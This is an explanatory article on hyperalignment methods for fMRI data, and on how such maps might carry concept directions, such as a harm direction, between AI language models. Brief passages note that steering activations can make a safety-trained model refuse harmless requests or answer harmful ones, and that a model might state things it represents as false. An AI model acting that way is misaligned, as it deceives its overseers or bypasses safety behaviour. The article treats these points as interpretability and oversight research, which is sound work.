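# What hyperalignment of human brains teaches about mapping AI concepts

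## Why internal codes are hard to compare

Hyperalignment is a family of neuroscience methods that translate the activity patterns of different people's brains into one shared space. Two people who watch the same film take in much the same information, but their brain activity differs in its fine detail, so what a researcher learns from one brain is hard to apply to the other. Older methods match brains by their anatomy, while hyperalignment matches them by how they respond or how their parts connect. *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method. *Hyperalignment*, a later overview from the same group, traces the name to "hyperspace", because the matching takes place in a space with hundreds of dimensions rather than the three dimensions of the skull.

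AI models pose a similar difficulty. A language model turns each input into long lists of numbers, and researchers can find some human concepts in those lists, but two separately trained models will represent the same concept with different numbers. A map like the ones neuroscientists fit between brains might connect the two models, or a model and people.

### What an fMRI scan measures

Most hyperalignment work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly, through the blood. Active neurons need more energy, so the flow and oxygen content of the nearby blood change, and the scanner detects the resulting change in the local magnetic signal. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* reports that the blood response lags the neural activity by a few seconds.

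At each time point, the scanner returns one number for each voxel, a small block of tissue. A typical voxel measures 2 to 4 mm on a side (Weldon and Olman, 2020, *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*), and grey matter holds roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. A single number would therefore cover about 1.35 million neurons in a 3 mm cube of pure grey matter. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, an explainer for general readers, compares a voxel to a grain of rice and counts about 150,000 of them in a typical brain.

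One voxel carries little information about what a person is looking at, much less than the pattern over many voxels. Weldon and Olman cite studies that decoded the orientation of a visual stimulus from 3 mm voxels in the first visual area of the cortex, even though neurons with similar preferences cluster in columns only 0.2 to 0.5 mm wide.

Researchers treat such patterns as geometry. Haxby and colleagues took 1,000 voxels from the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that responds to faces, objects and places. At any moment those voxels give 1,000 readings. Listed in a fixed order, the readings are the coordinates of one point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, one per voxel. Distances in that space follow the same arithmetic as distances on graph paper. A different picture gives a different point, and a film gives a path. The film in this experiment yielded 2,205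 time points, three seconds apart, so each person's record was a table with 2,205 rows, one per time point, and 1,000 columns, one per voxel.

### Why matching the anatomy is not enough

Comparing two such tables requires some idea of which column in one brain corresponds to which column in the other. The traditional method is anatomical alignment, in which software warps each scan until its landmarks match those of a standard template. The same coordinates then refer to the same physical location in everyone. However, *Procrustes Analysis for High-Dimensional Data* points out that functional regions do not line up consistently with those landmarks.

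The method works fairly well at a coarse scale. Living and non-living things produce activity in different parts of the ventral temporal cortex, in much the same order from person to person, and most people have a face-responsive region and a place-responsive region in roughly the expected spots. Finer distinctions, such as those between two animals' faces or two buildings, seem to depend on smaller features of the layout. Haxby and colleagues noted that nobody had reported a consistent arrangement of those features across brains.

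They measured how much information anatomical alignment loses by using classifiers, programs that learn to tell from a brain pattern what a person is viewing. For seven categories of faces and objects, a classifier trained on a person's own data was right 63.2% of the time, and one trained on other people's anatomically aligned data was right 44.6% of the time. Guessing would give 14.3%. For six animal species, accuracy was 68.9% with the person's own data and 37.4% with other people's, and guessing would give 16.7%. Anatomical alignment clearly preserves some information, since both cross-person results are well above chance. But accuracy fell more for the animals (31.5 percentage points against 18.6), where all the distinctions are of the finer kind.

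The warping itself does not seem to explain the poor accuracy across people, although it resamples the data and could blur it. *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation* tested this with finger movements. Classifiers trained and tested on the same person reached 94.7% accuracy before the warp and 94.0% after it, a difference well within chance variation. Classifiers trained on other people's anatomically aligned data reached 46.0%. So the warp preserves the information, but classifiers trained on other people's brains fail to pick up much of it.

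It is less clear why brains differ at this scale, but the layout can evidently vary without much effect on what the brain does. Weldon and Olman mention ocular dominance columns, strips of visual cortex that favour one eye. Only some species have them, and they vary between members of one species with no demonstrable difference in vision. But small offsets greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. In a preliminary study that Weldon and Olman describe, shifting the test region by one 0.8 mm voxel lowered accuracy significantly.

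Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging neighbouring voxels. *Effects of connectivity hyperalignment (CHA) on estimated brain network properties* calls this a partial remedy, because it mixes strong-signal voxels with weak-signal ones and loses spatial detail. Many pattern classifiers therefore work only for the person whose data they were trained on. Better scanners have not removed the problem. In *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025) still start from the observation that anatomical alignment leaves much of the functional variation in place.

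### Representational geometry

If individual voxels do not match, we can look instead at the distances between patterns, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) propose in *Representational geometry*. The representational geometry of a brain region is the set of distances between the patterns that different inputs produce there. Suppose Anna and Ben each look at a cat, a dog and a house while a scanner reads two voxels in each brain. The numbers are invented, and a negative value means activity below the resting level.

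| Picture | Anna (voxel 1, voxel 2) | Ben (voxel 1, voxel 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (5, 10) | (11, 2) |
| Dog | (10, 10) | (14, −2) |
| House | (10, −5) | (2, −11) |

The two brains have little in common when compared voxel by voxel. Anna's second voxel responds strongly to both animals, and Ben's barely responds to either. If a classifier assigns each of Ben's patterns to the nearest of Anna's three points, it will label them all "house", which is no better than guessing.

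In Anna's brain, the cat and the dog are 5 units apart, the dog and the house 15, and the cat and the house about 15.8. The distances in Ben's brain are the same. Both brains place the two animals close together and the house far away, and the only difference is that Ben's triangle sits at another angle to the axes. Rotating his three points anticlockwise by about 53 degrees around the origin moves them onto Anna's. The original form of hyperalignment searches for this kind of rotation, called a Procrustes rotation, in hundreds of dimensions.

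Kriegeskorte and Kievit put the distances in a table with one row and one column per item, called the representational dissimilarity matrix. The correlation between two people's tables measures how similar their geometries are, and nobody has to match their voxels first. The same method can compare a brain with a computer model, or one species with another. The geometry also gives more information than a classifier's accuracy, since a classifier could separate animals from houses in many quite different arrangements of points.

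*Hyperalignment* defines information as these relationships between patterns, which makes the behaviour of any single voxel secondary. This definition is a choice, and the data support it only roughly. The overview calls the geometry "highly similar across brains", but it also reports an average correlation of 0.21 between people's local geometries for moments of a film when their brains are aligned by anatomy alone. Scanner noise accounts for part of the shortfall, and mismatched regions account for some of it too, because the correlation rises to 0.32 after hyperalignment moves information between neighbouring patches of cortex.

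A high similarity score also doesn't provide a way to translate one system's patterns into the other's. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes measuring how similar two systems' representations are from bridging them, which means bringing them into a shared space where individual patterns can be compared. It treats increasing the similarity, by changing one of the systems, as a further aim. Comparing distance tables is mainly a way to measure similarity. Using Anna's classifier to read Ben's thoughts of cats requires bridging.

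### Concepts inside an AI model

A language model is a neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each piece of text as a list of numbers called an activation. Like a pattern of voxels, an activation is a point in a space of many dimensions, but researchers can read every number in an activation exactly and without delay.

A concept here is a category or property that people can name and sort examples by, such as cat, plural, toxic or harmful. Much current work assumes that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, and that moving further along the direction corresponds to more of the concept. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) calls this assumption the linear representation hypothesis.

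Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, describe how researchers find a direction for harm. They gather harmful and harmless prompts, run them through the model and record the activation for each one at a chosen layer. They average the activations within each group, μ₁ for harmful and μ₀ for harmless, and subtract. Scaled to unit length, the harm direction is

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖.

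The alternative is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability: p = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Either method gives a direction that can be used to measure how strongly a prompt registers as harmful. It can also be used to change the model's behavior, since pushing activations along the direction can make a safety-trained model refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones.

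A direction depends on the coordinates. For example, subtracting the house from the average of the two animals gives Anna an "animal" direction of (−2.5, 15), which is almost entirely voxel 2. Ben's is (10.5, 11), which draws on both voxels about equally, so using Anna's direction in Ben's brain would measure the wrong thing.

Even within one model, the direction is less fixed than the formula suggests. Karlekar and colleagues point out that a direction learned in one context often fails in another, for instance when the training set contains blunt harmful requests and the new ones are framed as role-play. The direction may track something that merely accompanied harm in the training examples, or the model may encode harm somewhat differently in the two settings. To address this, they split each direction into a part common to all contexts and a correction for each one. Before translating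 a harm direction from one model to another, it is therefore important to know which examples it was learned from.

The word "direction" can refer to either a difference of averages or a set of probe weights. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that these are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length. Rotating the space changes both in the same way. But if the first coordinate doubles, the first entry of the difference doubles too, while the first probe weight must halve for the probe to give the same answers. A map between models that stretches the space must therefore treat the two differently.

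Probes find only the concepts someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from the activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model has more features to represent than it has neurons and packs them in as overlapping directions. An SAE is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

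h ≈ b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where the *W*s are the directions, *b* is a fixed offset and most of the *x*s are zero for any given input. Each direction is an SAE feature. Researchers inspect the inputs that switch a feature on, and often they can put a name to it. The names are human guesses, and the method has not swept the field: *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than simple linear methods.

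### Similar information, different coordinates

The numbering of a network's internal units is arbitrary. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) explains that one can reorder the hidden units and adjust the next layer to match without changing the network's function. There is therefore no more reason to expect unit 412 in one model to correspond to unit 412 in another than to expect two brains' voxels to correspond after a poor anatomical match. Yao and colleagues conclude from such cases that, in general, a measurement describes how the network is written rather than the model itself if it changes when someone rewrites the network without changing what it computes.

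The simplest demonstration comes from training the same network several times. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, which reduces each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers. Each time the network is trained from scratch, these coordinates change, but the angles between the points stay approximately the same. The coordinates differ because each training run starts from a different random point, much as Anna and Ben differ because of their life histories.

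Large language models from different developers arrange words in similar but not identical ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared how 23 models from five families arrange 1,456 words, using each model's sensitivity to changes in its activations. On a similarity score where 1 means proportional geometries, pairs from different families averaged 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 in late layers. When the researchers shuffled the word labels, the score fell to 0.002. Some of the agreement comes from the trained table that converts activations into output words, because a related score was still 0.57 after the researchers reset the layers in between to random values.

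The mismatch is even clearer between a model and a person, because a voxel and a network unit have no natural pairing and the two spaces may have different numbers of dimensions. But both can be given the same input. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared the activations of 12 language models with fMRI recordings from people who read the same 627 sentences. Randomly rotating a model's activations preserves their geometry but scrambles the axes, which made it possible to test separately whether the axes themselves line up. The title describes the axes as "partially canonical", so rotation can lose meaningful information.

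Translating an AI system's internal code would help people oversee it, which means checking and correcting what it does. An overseer who can read a model's answers may also want to know whether it represented a request as harmful while complying, or represented its own statement as false while making it. A probe can address such questions, but only in the model it came from, and only as well as its training examples allow. Examples of deceit are harder to collect and label than examples of plural nouns. With a reliable map between internal codes, overseers could identify a concept once and then find it in the next model, or link it to the way people represent the same thing. An unreliable map would give them false reassurance. Neuroscientists have been building and testing such maps between human brains since 2011, and the question is which of their lessons apply to AI models.

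## How hyperalignment rotates brains into a common space

Hyperalignment starts with a table for each person, with a row for each time point and a column for each voxel. Everyone watches the same film, so only the rows correspond across people. The method keeps the rows and replaces each person's columns with weighted sums of that person's voxels, chosen to make the tables match.

Write Bᵢ for the table of person *i* and Rᵢ for that person's weights, a square table with one row per voxel and one column per dimension of the common space. Multiplying the two gives BᵢRᵢ, which is the same recording in common coordinates. Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022), in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*, write the general goal as

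minimise Σᵢ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖²,

where M is the average of everyone's transformed tables. The expression ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖² means: subtract one table from the other, square every entry and add up the squares.

If the weights could take any value, setting them all to zero would turn everyone's data into the same table of zeros. A Procrustes rotation therefore requires RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped and I is the table that leaves everything unchanged. A table of weights with this property is called orthogonal. It can rotate or mirror the space, but it cannot stretch or squash it.

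### Solving for two brains

With only two brains, B and a target M, the best rotation has an exact formula. The squared distance between them expands to

‖BR − M‖² = ‖B‖² + ‖M‖² − 2 tr(RᵀBᵀM).

The last term comes from multiplying each entry of BR by the matching entry of M and adding the products ("tr", the trace, is the sum of a table's diagonal entries). The first two terms are fixed, because rotating points does not change their distances from the origin. So the distance is smallest for the rotation that makes the last term largest, and so makes the rotated recording rise and fall with the target as much as possible.

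A standard operation called singular value decomposition (SVD) finds it. The SVD splits any table into a turn, a stretch along the axes and another turn:

BᵀM = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the stretch factors on its diagonal. The trace can never exceed the sum of the stretch factors, and it reaches that sum when

R = UVᵀ.

In other words, the formula keeps the two turns and drops the stretch.

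A small invented example can be worked by hand. Two people look at a face and a house while a scanner reads two voxels in each brain. Brain 1 responds with (2, 0) to the face and (0, 1) to the house. Brain 2 responds with (0, 2) to the face and (−1, 0) to the house. With brain 1 as the target, and each inner bracket as a row,

B = [[0, 2], [−1, 0]] and M = [[2, 0], [0, 1]].

Swapping the rows and columns of B and multiplying by M gives

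BᵀM = [[0, −1], [2, 0]] · [[2, 0], [0, 1]] = [[0, −1], [4, 0]].

This table shows which voxels go together. The 4 is there because brain 2's second voxel and brain 1's first voxel both respond to the face. The −1 is there because brain 2's first voxel drops for the house, while brain 1's second voxel rises. The SVD of the table is

U = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], Σ = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], V = [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

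Since V changes nothing here, R = UVᵀ = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], which is a quarter turn clockwise. Multiplying brain 2's face by R gives (0, 2)R = (2, 0), and multiplying its house gives (−1, 0)R = (0, 1). Both now match brain 1. The squared distance between the two tables was 10 before the turn and is 5 + 5 − 2 × 5 = 0 after it.

The benefit comes with an item that played no part in the fitting. Suppose brain 2 responds to a third picture with (−0.5, 1.5). A classifier that knows only brain 1's two patterns would label this a house, since the point lies 0.71 from brain 1's house and 2.92 from its face. The rotation sends the point to

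(−0.5, 1.5)R = (1.5, 0.5),

which is 0.71 from brain 1's face and 1.58 from its house. The classifier now answers "face", in agreement with brain 2's own patterns, where the new item also lies 0.71 from the face. Multiplying by Rᵀ reverses the translation and takes (1.5, 0.5) back to (−0.5, 1.5), so patterns can travel from the common space into any individual's voxels too.

Haxby and colleagues regard this as the main advantage over comparing tables of distances. A distance table covers only the items in the experiment, whereas R consists of weights for voxels and can transform any later recording from the same voxels. It does so reliably only in the directions that the fitting data constrain. Two pictures are enough to determine a rotation in two dimensions, but they would leave almost all of a rotation in 500 dimensions undetermined, which is one reason for using a long and varied film.

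### From two brains to a group

With more than two people there is no such formula, because the best rotations depend on the group mean, which itself depends on the rotations. Hyperalignment therefore goes through the group several times.

In the 2011 study, the researchers picked one person arbitrarily as the reference. They rotated a second person's data onto the reference and averaged the two, rotated a third person's data onto that average, and continued until everyone was included. In a second pass, they rotated each person's original data onto the reference produced by the first pass and averaged the results across the group. In the last pass, they computed each person's final rotation onto that group average.

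The second pass corrects an imbalance in the first, where each new person is averaged in equal parts with the existing reference, so the newest person always has half the weight. After 21 people, the first two would count for about a millionth each. The mean at the end of the second pass weights everyone equally. *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome* (Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby, 2018) describes a version in which the target in the second pass is already an equal average. It leaves out the person whose data are being rotated, so that nobody's data are matched partly to their own noise.

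Andreella and colleagues object that the common space still depends on the order in which people enter the alignment. A group of *m* people can enter in *m*! orders, about 5 × 10¹⁹ for 21 people, and each order can produce a different space. If two common spaces differ only by a rotation, every distance between patterns is the same in both, so a classifier that relies on distances will give the same answers. *Hyperalignment* also reports that using another person as the reference produces a similar alignment. The order matters more for interpreting a single axis of the common space or drawing the aligned data on a picture of the brain, because the axis and the picture could both change with it.

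### Why a rotation cannot change the geometry

The distance between two patterns *x* and *y* comes from the difference between them, *x* − *y*. After rotation the squared distance is

‖xR − yR‖² = (x − y)RRᵀ(x − y)ᵀ = ‖x − y‖²,

because RRᵀ = I for any orthogonal table. Brain 2's face and house are √5 ≈ 2.24 apart before the quarter turn and √5 apart after it. The same holds for every pair of patterns, so a person's representational geometry is exactly the same before and after a rotation.

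A rotation therefore cannot make two people's geometries more alike than they already were. Suppose brain 2 had responded to the house with (−2, 0) instead of (−1, 0). The best rotation would still be the quarter turn, and it would send the house to (0, 2), one unit away from brain 1's (0, 1). A method that could stretch one axis would remove this mismatch, but the Procrustes rotation preserves it as a difference between the two brains that rotating the coordinates cannot explain.

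Hyperalignment is deliberately restricted to rotations because they preserve all the relationships between patterns described as information in the overview. The restriction also limits how far the fitting can distort one person's data to make them match other people's.

### What the first study found

Haxby and colleagues scanned 21 people while they watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. They selected the 500 voxels in each hemisphere's ventral temporal cortex whose responses to the film were most similar across people, and they aligned the two hemispheres separately. Ten of the participants, at Princeton, also looked at still pictures of seven categories: women's, men's, monkeys' and dogs' faces, houses, chairs and shoes. The other 11, at Dartmouth, looked at pictures of ladybirds, luna moths, mallards, warblers, ring-tailed lemurs and squirrel monkeys.

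The film test used 18-second segments, each made up of six scans. For each segment, a program correlated one person's response with the other people's average response to that segment and to more than 1,000 others of the same length. The classification was correct only if the matching segment had the highest correlation. For the still pictures, the researchers trained a standard classifier on other people's responses and used it to predict each picture's category. They could compare this between-subject classification with a classifier trained on the person's own data, which wasn't possible for the film because each person saw each scene only once.

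| Task | Guessing | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment | Hyperalignment, 35 dimensions | Person's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | 68.3% | – |
| Faces and objects | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 67.6% | 68.9% |

Rotation more than doubled accuracy on the film. On the pictures, it brought classifiers trained on other people's brains up to the level of classifiers trained on the person's own. The two kinds of classifier also made similar mistakes. With the faces and objects, the hyperaligned classifier distinguished human faces from animal faces and monkeys from dogs, but not women's faces from men's. With the animals, most of its mistakes were between the two insects, the two birds, or the two primates. The similarity in mistakes makes it less likely that the high accuracy came from a crude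 signal common to everyone.

The translation may have lost some information despite the equal accuracy, because the classifier trained on other people had more examples, which could have made up for the loss. For faces and objects, it learned from 441 patterns from nine brains, while the classifier trained on the person's own data learned from 49. For the animals, the numbers were 540 and 54. Haxby and colleagues acknowledge that more data from each person would improve the within-person result, and that their study could not measure how much of each person's code is idiosyncratic.

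Later results are more modest. Bazeille, DuPre and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of functional alignment using inter-subject decoding*, compared several alignment methods on several datasets and found that the best recovered about half of the signal that anatomical alignment loses. The gain can also be small outside the visual areas. In *Hyperalignment of motor cortical areas based on motor imagery during action observation*, participants imagined lifting, knocking or throwing, and classifiers trained on other people's data predicted which action they were imagining. Peak accuracy in the motor areas was 47.5% after hyperalignment and 38.75% after anatomical alignment, while chance was 33.3%. Typical accuracy across the maps was lower.

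### Testing on data the map has not seen

A flexible map can make unrelated brain patterns appear to agree. A rotation in 500 dimensions has 124,750 adjustable numbers (500 × 499 / 2). With a single time point, some rotation will always align one person's pattern with another's, even if one of them was watching a film and the other was asleep. A few dozen time points hardly reduce the problem, because random patterns in 500 dimensions lie nearly at right angles to one another, and a rotation can bring one such set of patterns close to any other. Researchers who fitted a map to these time points and tested it on the same ones would find close agreement even if the data were pure noise.

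Researchers can avoid this error, called circularity, by keeping the test data out of every step of the fitting. Haxby and colleagues selected the voxels and computed the rotations using data from one half of the film, then classified segments from the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. They also compared each test person's segments with a group average that excluded that person. Rotations that fitted only the noise in one half would not have helped classify segments from the other, where the noise was different.

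The picture experiments separated the data more strictly. The rotations came from the film alone. The classifier was trained on other people's responses in all the scanning runs but one, and tested on the remaining person's responses in the run left out. Leaving out a run matters because everyone's data from one run could share some quirk of that run, which the classifier might learn instead of the category.

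Later studies also keep the data used for alignment separate from the data used for testing. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* fitted the rotations on three runs of the nature documentary *Life* and evaluated them on the fourth. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* took its alignment from a separate session in which participants watched about an hour of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, and applied it to 90 response patterns from the main experiment.

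Testing a map on held-out data guards against fitting noise, but it doesn't show that the map works for every kind of input. For example, if a map fitted on the first half of an adventure film also works on the second half, that shows it holds for scenes like those in the first half.

### How many dimensions the common space needs

After the rotations, the common space still had 1,000 dimensions, as many as there were voxels. To find out how many the classifiers needed, Haxby and colleagues ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the group's average response to the film. PCA rotates the axes again so that the first points in the direction along which the data vary most, the second in the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers then repeated the classification with only the first few axes.

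Accuracy kept rising beyond 20 dimensions, and with 35 it was about as good as with all 1,000. Adding dimensions had a similar effect among the Princeton participants alone and among the Dartmouth participants alone, who had been in different scanners. Each person's final map is therefore a table with 1,000 rows and 35 columns. Each column is a pattern of weights over that person's voxels. The group shares the response that goes with each column, but the layout of the weights differs from brain to brain.

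These tests required 35 dimensions, but that is not necessarily the number of dimensions in the ventral temporal cortex. The overview reports that the 35 dimensions account for 58% of the variance in responses to the film, measured on independent data. Some of the remainder is presumably noise, but some may be information that the classifiers did not need. Only about ten dimensions were enough for narrower sets of pictures, but those dimensions did not work well for other material.

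Dropping dimensions also removes the guarantee that distances are preserved. If we kept only the first coordinate of brain 1, the face would be at 2 and the house at 0, and the distance between them would shrink from 2.24 to 2. Dropping dimensions can still help in practice, because the discarded dimensions may contain more noise than signal.

### Covering the whole cortex with searchlights

A region of 1,000 voxels is a small part of the brain. Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby counted 54,034 voxels, each 3 mm wide, in the grey matter of the cortex. A single rotation for all of them would have about 2.9 billion entries per person, and Andreella and colleagues consider the required SVD infeasible. It could also mix voxels from opposite ends of the brain. A weighted sum of visual and motor voxels might match well across people during one film, but would be hard to interpret as a place in the cortex.

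Guntupalli, Hanke and colleagues (2016), in *A Model of Representational Spaces in Human Cortex*, extended the method to the whole cortex. Their solution was to compute many small rotations within overlapping patches called searchlights and then combine them. The 2018 paper gives the procedure in detail:

1. Place a disc with a radius of 20 mm around each of 20,484 points on the cortical surface. Neighbouring points are about 3 mm apart, so the discs overlap heavily.
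2. Within each disc, keep the 70% of voxels that agree best across people, about 235 on average, and run ordinary hyperalignment on them. This gives each person one small rotation per disc.
3. Extend each small rotation to the size of the whole cortex by filling in zeros everywhere outside its disc.
4. Add up all the extended tables to get one large table of weights per person.

In the final table, 98.7% of the entries are zero because voxels more than about 4 cm apart never share a disc. Voxels close together share many discs, so the sum gives more weight to short moves than to long ones. A larger disc can correct larger displacements between brains but makes the result less precise about location. According to the overview, nobody had systematically examined which size is best. *Effects of connectivity hyperalignment (CHA) on estimated brain network properties* later used a 10 mm radius,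 because larger discs added little agreement between people and took longer to compute.

Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby tested the result on 11 of the film's viewers, using spheres of about 100 voxels in 24 regions associated with vision, hearing, thought and social perception. The task was to identify 15-second segments of the film from among more than 1,300 alternatives. The classifiers' average accuracy was 1.04% with anatomical alignment and 13.65% with hyperalignment, compared with less than 0.1% for guessing. These figures are far below the first study's 70.6%, mainly because the spheres are small and many of the regions are not primarily visual.

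The same maps raised the similarity of people's local geometries from 0.21 to 0.32, as mentioned earlier. *Hyperalignment* puts the increase at between 46% and 75% in two film studies. Although a rotation cannot change any distances, the similarity can rise because searchlight hyperalignment can move information across the border of a small patch, and the patch's geometry depends on which information lies inside it.

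A made-up example with three voxels in a row shows this. Both brains respond to a face, a house and a shoe, but each response in brain 2 is one voxel further along than in brain 1, and the last one wraps around to the first voxel.

| Picture | Brain 1 | Brain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Face | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| House | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Shoe | (0, 0, 3) | (3, 0, 0) |

Over all three voxels, the two geometries are identical. If we take only the first two voxels as a patch, they differ. In brain 1's patch, the face and the house are furthest apart (2.24) and the house and the shoe are closest (1). In brain 2's patch, the face and the shoe are furthest apart (3.61) and the face and the house are closest (2). The two patches seem to represent the pictures differently, although the only difference is where the border falls.

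A rotation of all three voxels moves brain 2's responses back by one place. It preserves every distance in the full space, but brain 2's patch now contains the same responses as brain 1's, so the patch geometries match. A rotation fitted to the two-voxel patch alone would have left the patch's geometry unchanged. The same is true of the rotation in the 2011 study, which stayed within one region.

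Besides moving information across borders, the searchlight method can strengthen some responses and weaken others, because its large table is a sum of rotations, which is generally not itself a rotation. Andreella and colleagues criticise the method because it therefore no longer guarantees that the original relationships survive. The overview replies that the geometry is mostly preserved locally. But a sum that gives less weight to noisy voxels could make people's brains look more alike without matching anything between them.

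Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby checked for this effect with a related version of the method, which matches brains by how each spot's activity correlates with the rest of the cortex. They applied the same kind of weighting to each person's data but used a different reference brain for each person, which filtered the data without matching people to one another. The average agreement between people's connection patterns was 0.15 with anatomical alignment, 0.22 with filtering alone and 0.67 with full hyperalignment, so filtering explains only a small part of the gain in that measure. They did not report the same control for the geometry scores, where the gain is smaller and filtering could account for more of it.

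The evidence suggests that hyperalignment does not raise agreement merely by blurring the data, as adding up so many overlapping rotations might. In anatomically aligned data, one person's response at a given spot agrees with other people's responses 3 mm away almost as well as with their responses at the same spot. After hyperalignment, agreement drops steeply over the same 3 mm. If the method had blurred neighbouring voxels together, the drop should have become shallower.

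There are other ways to keep the mixing local. One is to divide the cortex into regions that do not overlap and rotate each separately. Every regional map then remains a true rotation, although information cannot cross the borders. Bazeille and colleagues found this piecewise approach more accurate than searchlights and much cheaper to compute. Another is to build a preference for nearby voxels into the fitting itself. Andreella and colleagues do this by replacing BᵀM with

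BᵀM + kF

before the SVD. The entry of F for two voxels is e⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the distance between them, so it is 1 for a voxel paired with itself and falls towards zero for distant pairs. The number *k* sets how strongly anatomy counts: at zero the method is the ordinary Procrustes rotation, and as *k* grows, the anatomical preference increasingly determines the answer. The result is still a rotation, so it preserves each person's geometry, and for a given target the added term makes the solution unique.

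## Looser and stricter maps between brains

A Procrustes rotation can turn one person's responses to any angle, but it cannot stretch them. Researchers have tried many other maps, some freer than a rotation and some more restricted. A freer map can correct differences between two brains and capture real correspondences that a more restricted map may miss, but it can also fit more of their noise.

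### Keeping only the shared dimensions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, introduced the shared response model (SRM). It describes each person's recording as

Xᵢ ≈ WᵢS, where WᵢᵀWᵢ = I.

Xᵢ is the recording of person *i*, here with one row per voxel and one column per time point. S is the shared response, with one row for each of *k* dimensions. Wᵢ holds the person's own layout, with one row per voxel and one column per shared dimension. The condition on Wᵢ makes its columns orthonormal, so each has length one and is at right angles to the others. Fitting minimizes Σᵢ ‖Xᵢ − WᵢS‖² over S and all the Wᵢ. Multiplying a new recording from person *i* by Wᵢᵀ then maps it into the shared space.

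The researcher chooses *k* in advance. With *k* = 50, a common choice, each pattern over 500 voxels shrinks to 50 numbers. The first hyperalignment study also reduced its common space, to 35 dimensions, but only after rotating everyone's data.

The reduction can change the geometry of the data, as Anna's and Ben's invented responses to a cat, a dog and a house show. With *k* = 1, the best weights are (0.71, 0.71) for Anna's two voxels and (0.99, −0.14) for Ben's. These weights give both people the same shared response of 10.6 to the cat, 14.1 to the dog and 3.5 to the house. The single dimension keeps 72% of the total squared response. In the full data, the cat is slightly further from the house than the dog is (15.8 against 15), but in the shared dimension the dog is further from the house (10.6 against 7.1).

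In real data, the discarded part contains scanner noise and responses found in only one person or some of the group. Chen and colleagues found that subtracting the shared response made differences between groups easier to detect, so the discarded part is not all noise.

The reduction complicates comparisons with other methods, because a classifier may do better just because it has fewer, cleaner dimensions. A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2021) suggested that ordinary hyperalignment might match the SRM if its output were also cut to 50 dimensions. In *Leveraging shared connectivity to aggregate heterogeneous datasets into a common response space*, Nastase, Liu and colleagues (2020) controlled for this by comparing a version of the SRM with a principal component analysis of the same size. That analysis reduces everyone's data with one set of weights, so it doesn't correct for differences in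 layout, and only the SRM's advantage over it can be attributed to alignment.

Feilong, Haxby and colleagues took a looser approach in 2023 with the individualised neural tuning model. It also splits a recording into a shared table, which describes the stimuli, and a personal table, which describes how each spot on the cortex responds to them. But the personal table does not have to be orthonormal, so it can capture differences in how strongly people respond to something as well as where they respond to it.

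### Stretching the axes

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows the map itself to stretch the data. Yousefnezhad and Zhang (2016), in *Local Discriminant Hyperalignment for multi-subject fMRI data alignment*, write CCA and hyperalignment as one problem with different constraints. Both bring the transformed tables BᵢRᵢ as close together as possible, subject to

RᵀAR = I.

If A is the identity matrix I, then R is a rotation. If A = BᵀB, the method is CCA, and the constraint becomes (BR)ᵀ(BR) = I. This constrains the transformed data BR rather than the weights R. Every dimension of the transformed data must have the same total squared response, and no two dimensions may be correlated.

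Rescaling removes mismatches that a rotation preserves. In an earlier example, brain 2 responded to a house twice as strongly as brain 1, and the best rotation left the two responses one unit apart. CCA rescales the axes of both brains so that the responses coincide.

CCA's rescaling also enlarges noise. Suppose the responses to a film vary by 10 units along one direction, mostly signal, and by 0.1 units along another, all noise. CCA gives both directions the same spread, which makes the noise a hundred times larger relative to the signal.

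Another problem is that most fMRI datasets have more voxels than time points (Yousefnezhad, Selvitella and colleagues, 2020, *Supervised Hyperalignment for multi-subject fMRI data alignment*). With 500 voxels and 300 time points, some weighted sum of the voxels will almost always reproduce any series of 300 numbers exactly. CCA can then find perfect agreement between any two recordings, even if the people watched different films.

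Regularised hyperalignment addresses both problems by mixing the two constraints:

A = (1 − α)BᵀB + αI.

At α = 0 the method is CCA, and at α = 1 it is a rotation, the same as ordinary hyperalignment. Andreella and colleagues tested it on brain recordings from three visual regions in people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. It classified film segments best at α = 1 in all three regions.

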